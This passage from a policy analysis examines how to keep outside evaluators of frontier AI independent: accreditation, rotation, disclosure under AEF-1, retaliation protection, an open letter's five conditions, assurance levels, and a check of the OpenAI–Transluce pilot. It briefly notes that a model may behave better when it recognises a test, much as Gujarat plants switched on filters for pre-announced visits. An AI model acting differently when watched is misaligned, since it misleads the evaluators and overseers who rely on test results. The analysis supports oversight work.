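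The Indian results also look less directly relevant because the auditors in Gujarat invented readings on a large scale, and nobody has shown that an AI evaluator has done anything similar. The more plausible danger in AI is that an evaluator slightly softens a judgement. Credit ratings may be a closer comparison, since they are also expert opinions. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The study suggests that fees can influence judgements as well as measurements, though it was not an experiment.

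Pollution auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The back-checkers came unannounced, but an AI evaluator can't easily hide a test from a model that checks every prompt for signs of one.

### Accreditation

An accreditation body decides which evaluators are competent and secure enough to do the work. This limits the developer's freedom to hire an obliging firm with no expertise or to reject a critical one as unqualified. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialties.

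They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. The AI version would be a non-profit so that it could keep up with the industry, but its standards would need government approval. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

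Accreditation takes time and money, and a small non-profit would find the paperwork and security requirements harder to meet than Accenture would. It also doesn't remove evaluators' wish to be hired again, and the auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though all of them had certificates.

In a field this small, the threat to withdraw accreditation may not be very credible. If only two organisations can test for a certain risk, withdrawing accreditation from one would leave developers with a single evaluator. An accreditation body would probably have to rely on milder penalties, such as publishing its criticisms or requiring a second evaluator to check the offender's next few reports.

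### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits how long one evaluator may work with one developer, to prevent financial dependence and the sympathy that grows between people who work together. Tech Policy Press' plan would require a change of evaluator after a set period, as the United Kingdom does for the auditors of listed companies. The United States considered the same rule for auditors in 2002 but did not adopt it, although three former heads of its financial regulator supported it.

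Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant shows that rotation achieves little when the client picks the replacement. An auditor that had to leave one plant still wanted work from other plants, which would all prefer a lenient auditor. Rotation should be more useful when a neutral body chooses the next evaluator.

The main drawback of rotating evaluators is that they take their knowledge of the developer's systems with them when they leave. An evaluator that needs a month to learn those systems spends a quarter of a four-month assessment doing so, but only 3% of a three-year one. A term of about three years, with some staff changing each year, would keep most of the knowledge and still bring in people who haven't grown used to the developer's habits.

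Cooling-off periods restrict where individual evaluators can work after an assessment. Besides limiting conflicts of interest, they can protect the developer's trade secrets, which is why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) suggests them. An evaluator who has spent months inside OpenAI would be a valuable recruit for Google. Developers may therefore accept cooling-off periods more readily than other arrangements in this section, particularly if the rules also bar evaluators from joining competitors.

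The burden of a rule barring researchers from joining any large developer for a year after an assessment would fall mostly on evaluators' staff. They would give up a well-paid option, and in a small field there may be few other jobs. Evaluators would have to raise salaries or pay people during the waiting period, and might still lose some of them. The rule also wouldn't address researchers' friendships with developers' staff or the shares they own in developers.

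### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Disclosure lets readers decide how much an evaluator's ties to a developer should reduce their trust, but it doesn't remove any dependence. It takes little more than the time to fill in a form. The Forum's version is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. It combines a standard with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their reports. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

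Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist also includes questions about specific ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these questions are full of loopholes. The one about employment covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. It misses someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it or is waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals normally ask about the recent past as well; *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

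Bak-Coleman points out that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list his previous job. In another example, an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers more than the question required.

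A second gap is that AEF-1 bars control of an evaluator by the developer whose model it is testing, but not by that developer's rivals. An evaluator would only have to disclose a rival's shares in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares. If it still holds them, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

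Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish for future access and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

These criticisms apply more to the checklist than to the standard. An evaluator that hid a job offer because no question covered it would still break the general rule on disclosing conflicts. But people overlook general rules more easily than specific questions, and outsiders can't tell when an evaluator has overlooked one. The Forum could close the checklist's gap on employment by adding two questions, one about the previous four years and one about current job talks.

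### Protection from retaliation

A developer can retaliate against an evaluator by suing it, cutting off its funding or refusing it access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours for evaluators as well as for independent researchers. These would protect only evaluators that follow established good practice, so a careless evaluator would still be liable for harm it caused. Tech Policy Press' plan adds penalties for developers that retaliate and a protected channel for evaluators to report interference.

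This protection works best against open retaliation, such as a lawsuit, which leaves evidence. A developer that is unhappy with a report can instead not invite the evaluator back and say that its priorities have changed, and nobody could prove otherwise. A contract could make this harder by covering several models in advance, or by requiring the developer to explain any refusal. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar rule within an assessment, requiring the developer to grant each request for information or give a specific reason for refusing.

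### The five conditions in the open letter of September 2026

AEF-1 covers third-party evaluations in general. After several chief executives promised to embed evaluators in their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September with minimum conditions for that kind of work. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with several heads of evaluation organisations. In summary, the letter sets five conditions:

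1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. They should have full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
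3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to talk freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering work. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after a harsh report.
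5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions are for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The first condition would probably exclude Accenture, because of its other business with Anthropic and OpenAI. The fifth specifies that evaluators should have the same access as a particular kind of employee, whereas Altman's pledge did not specify the kind. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the letter, and its signatories accept that somebody still needs to standardise and enforce such conditions.

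### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, also proposes that each report state how much confidence it can support, and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. These differ from the Access Levels described earlier, which set out what a developer gives an evaluator.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At higher levels, it relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. At the highest level, AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

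AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in the field in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all advanced AI. It recommends AAL-2, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The levels would show readers how much auditors depended on a developer for information, but would not remove that dependence. If a developer reported an AAL-1 audit of its monitoring of internal agents, readers would know that the outside auditors had largely relied on the company's own account. The paper also proposes that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model is safe under a certain monitoring system would expire when the developer replaced that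 system.

An advertised "AAL-2 audit" could also mislead customers who don't know that two higher levels exist, or that neither is achievable yet. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would benefit if developers had to buy more audits. This is a reason for someone else to decide which level a given audit has reached, though not a reason to reject the scheme.

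### Two ways the rules could backfire

Strict independence rules could exclude most of the people who are able to do evaluations. Suppose 40 people can competently test a model's ability to design pathogens. A rule barring anyone who worked or consulted for a developer in the past four years excludes 15 of them, and a rule barring anyone whose family members own shares in one excludes another five. If half of the remaining 20 are busy, ten are left to cover every developer. The evaluations would be more independent but might miss more dangers.

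Esposito and Zhang offer some support for this worry, arguing that as AI models improve, only the hardest test questions still distinguish good ones, and very few people can write them. They assume in their model that the cost of writing such questions rises faster and faster as AI models advance. Their evidence on the labour market comes from micro1, which supplies expert workers and so has an interest in those workers seeming scarce. But the basic point is plausible, and developers employ many of the same experts.

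A rule can limit a person's role without excluding them. Bak-Coleman cites two American heart associations, whose panels write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer help get the best performance out of an OpenAI model, while colleagues without such ties score the results and write the conclusions.

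The opposite danger is that auditors satisfy every rule and find nothing. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company that has caused harm could cite its clean audits as proof that it took reasonable care.

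The old audit system in Gujarat had qualified auditors, standard forms and annual reports, but the regulator considered the results so unreliable that its review of them was mostly a formality.

Even an honest report achieves little if nobody acts on it. In a second experiment in Gujarat, the researchers roughly doubled official inspections at randomly chosen plants. According to preliminary results in their longer account, the regulator cited those plants more than twice as often as the others, but costly penalties such as closure hardly increased and pollution did not fall significantly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations of AI "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. An agreement could set the consequences of a bad result in advance, for example by requiring the developer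 to stop using a model internally until it has fixed the fault.

### Checking the OpenAI–Transluce pilot against the letter

The table applies the letter's conditions to Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, using the terms that Transluce has published. The full contract is not public.

| Condition | Result | Term that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence and full editorial control | Partly met | Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
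| 2. Several evaluators, free to report disagreements | Partly met | OpenAI has signed four assessors, but no published term covers reporting disagreements |
| 3. Transparency, with narrow redactions | Partly met | Transluce can take concerns directly to a board committee, but OpenAI may request the removal of any "non-public information" |
| 4. Protection from retaliation | Unknown | No published term covers lawsuits or the loss of later access |
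| 5. Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Not met | Transluce gets selected models and tests, and OpenAI decides whether it gets more |

The first result is debatable, since a more generous reader might count the ban on internal-only results as a transparency problem and mark independence as met. But the statement about payment covers only this pilot, so that reader would also need to know whether OpenAI buys anything else from Transluce, which makes software for analysing AI agents.

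On the second condition, Mowshowitz considers all four assessors good choices. However, the letter asks for assessments to cover a range of priority risks, and the assessors' work at OpenAI is mostly about misaligned behaviour and how to detect it. None of the announced projects covers biological weapons or cyberattacks by outsiders.

The third condition is partly met, because Transluce has been open about its terms. But OpenAI can request redactions of "non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, so this right is far broader than the letter allows. Transluce's announcement also doesn't mention a time limit.

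Transluce takes no fee for the pilot, so OpenAI can't pressure it by threatening to withhold payment. But the details of the larger follow-up assessment are not settled, so Transluce will be writing its pilot report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the follow-up. A promise from OpenAI to go ahead with the follow-up whatever the pilot finds would solve most of this problem.

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce's chief executive signed the letter. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced terms that don't clearly meet any of the five conditions in full. It may have judged limited access better than none, and it disclosed the main restrictions. But if the organisation that leads the Forum couldn't get these conditions by negotiating, a smaller evaluator is unlikely to do better without the backing of a law or a neutral body.
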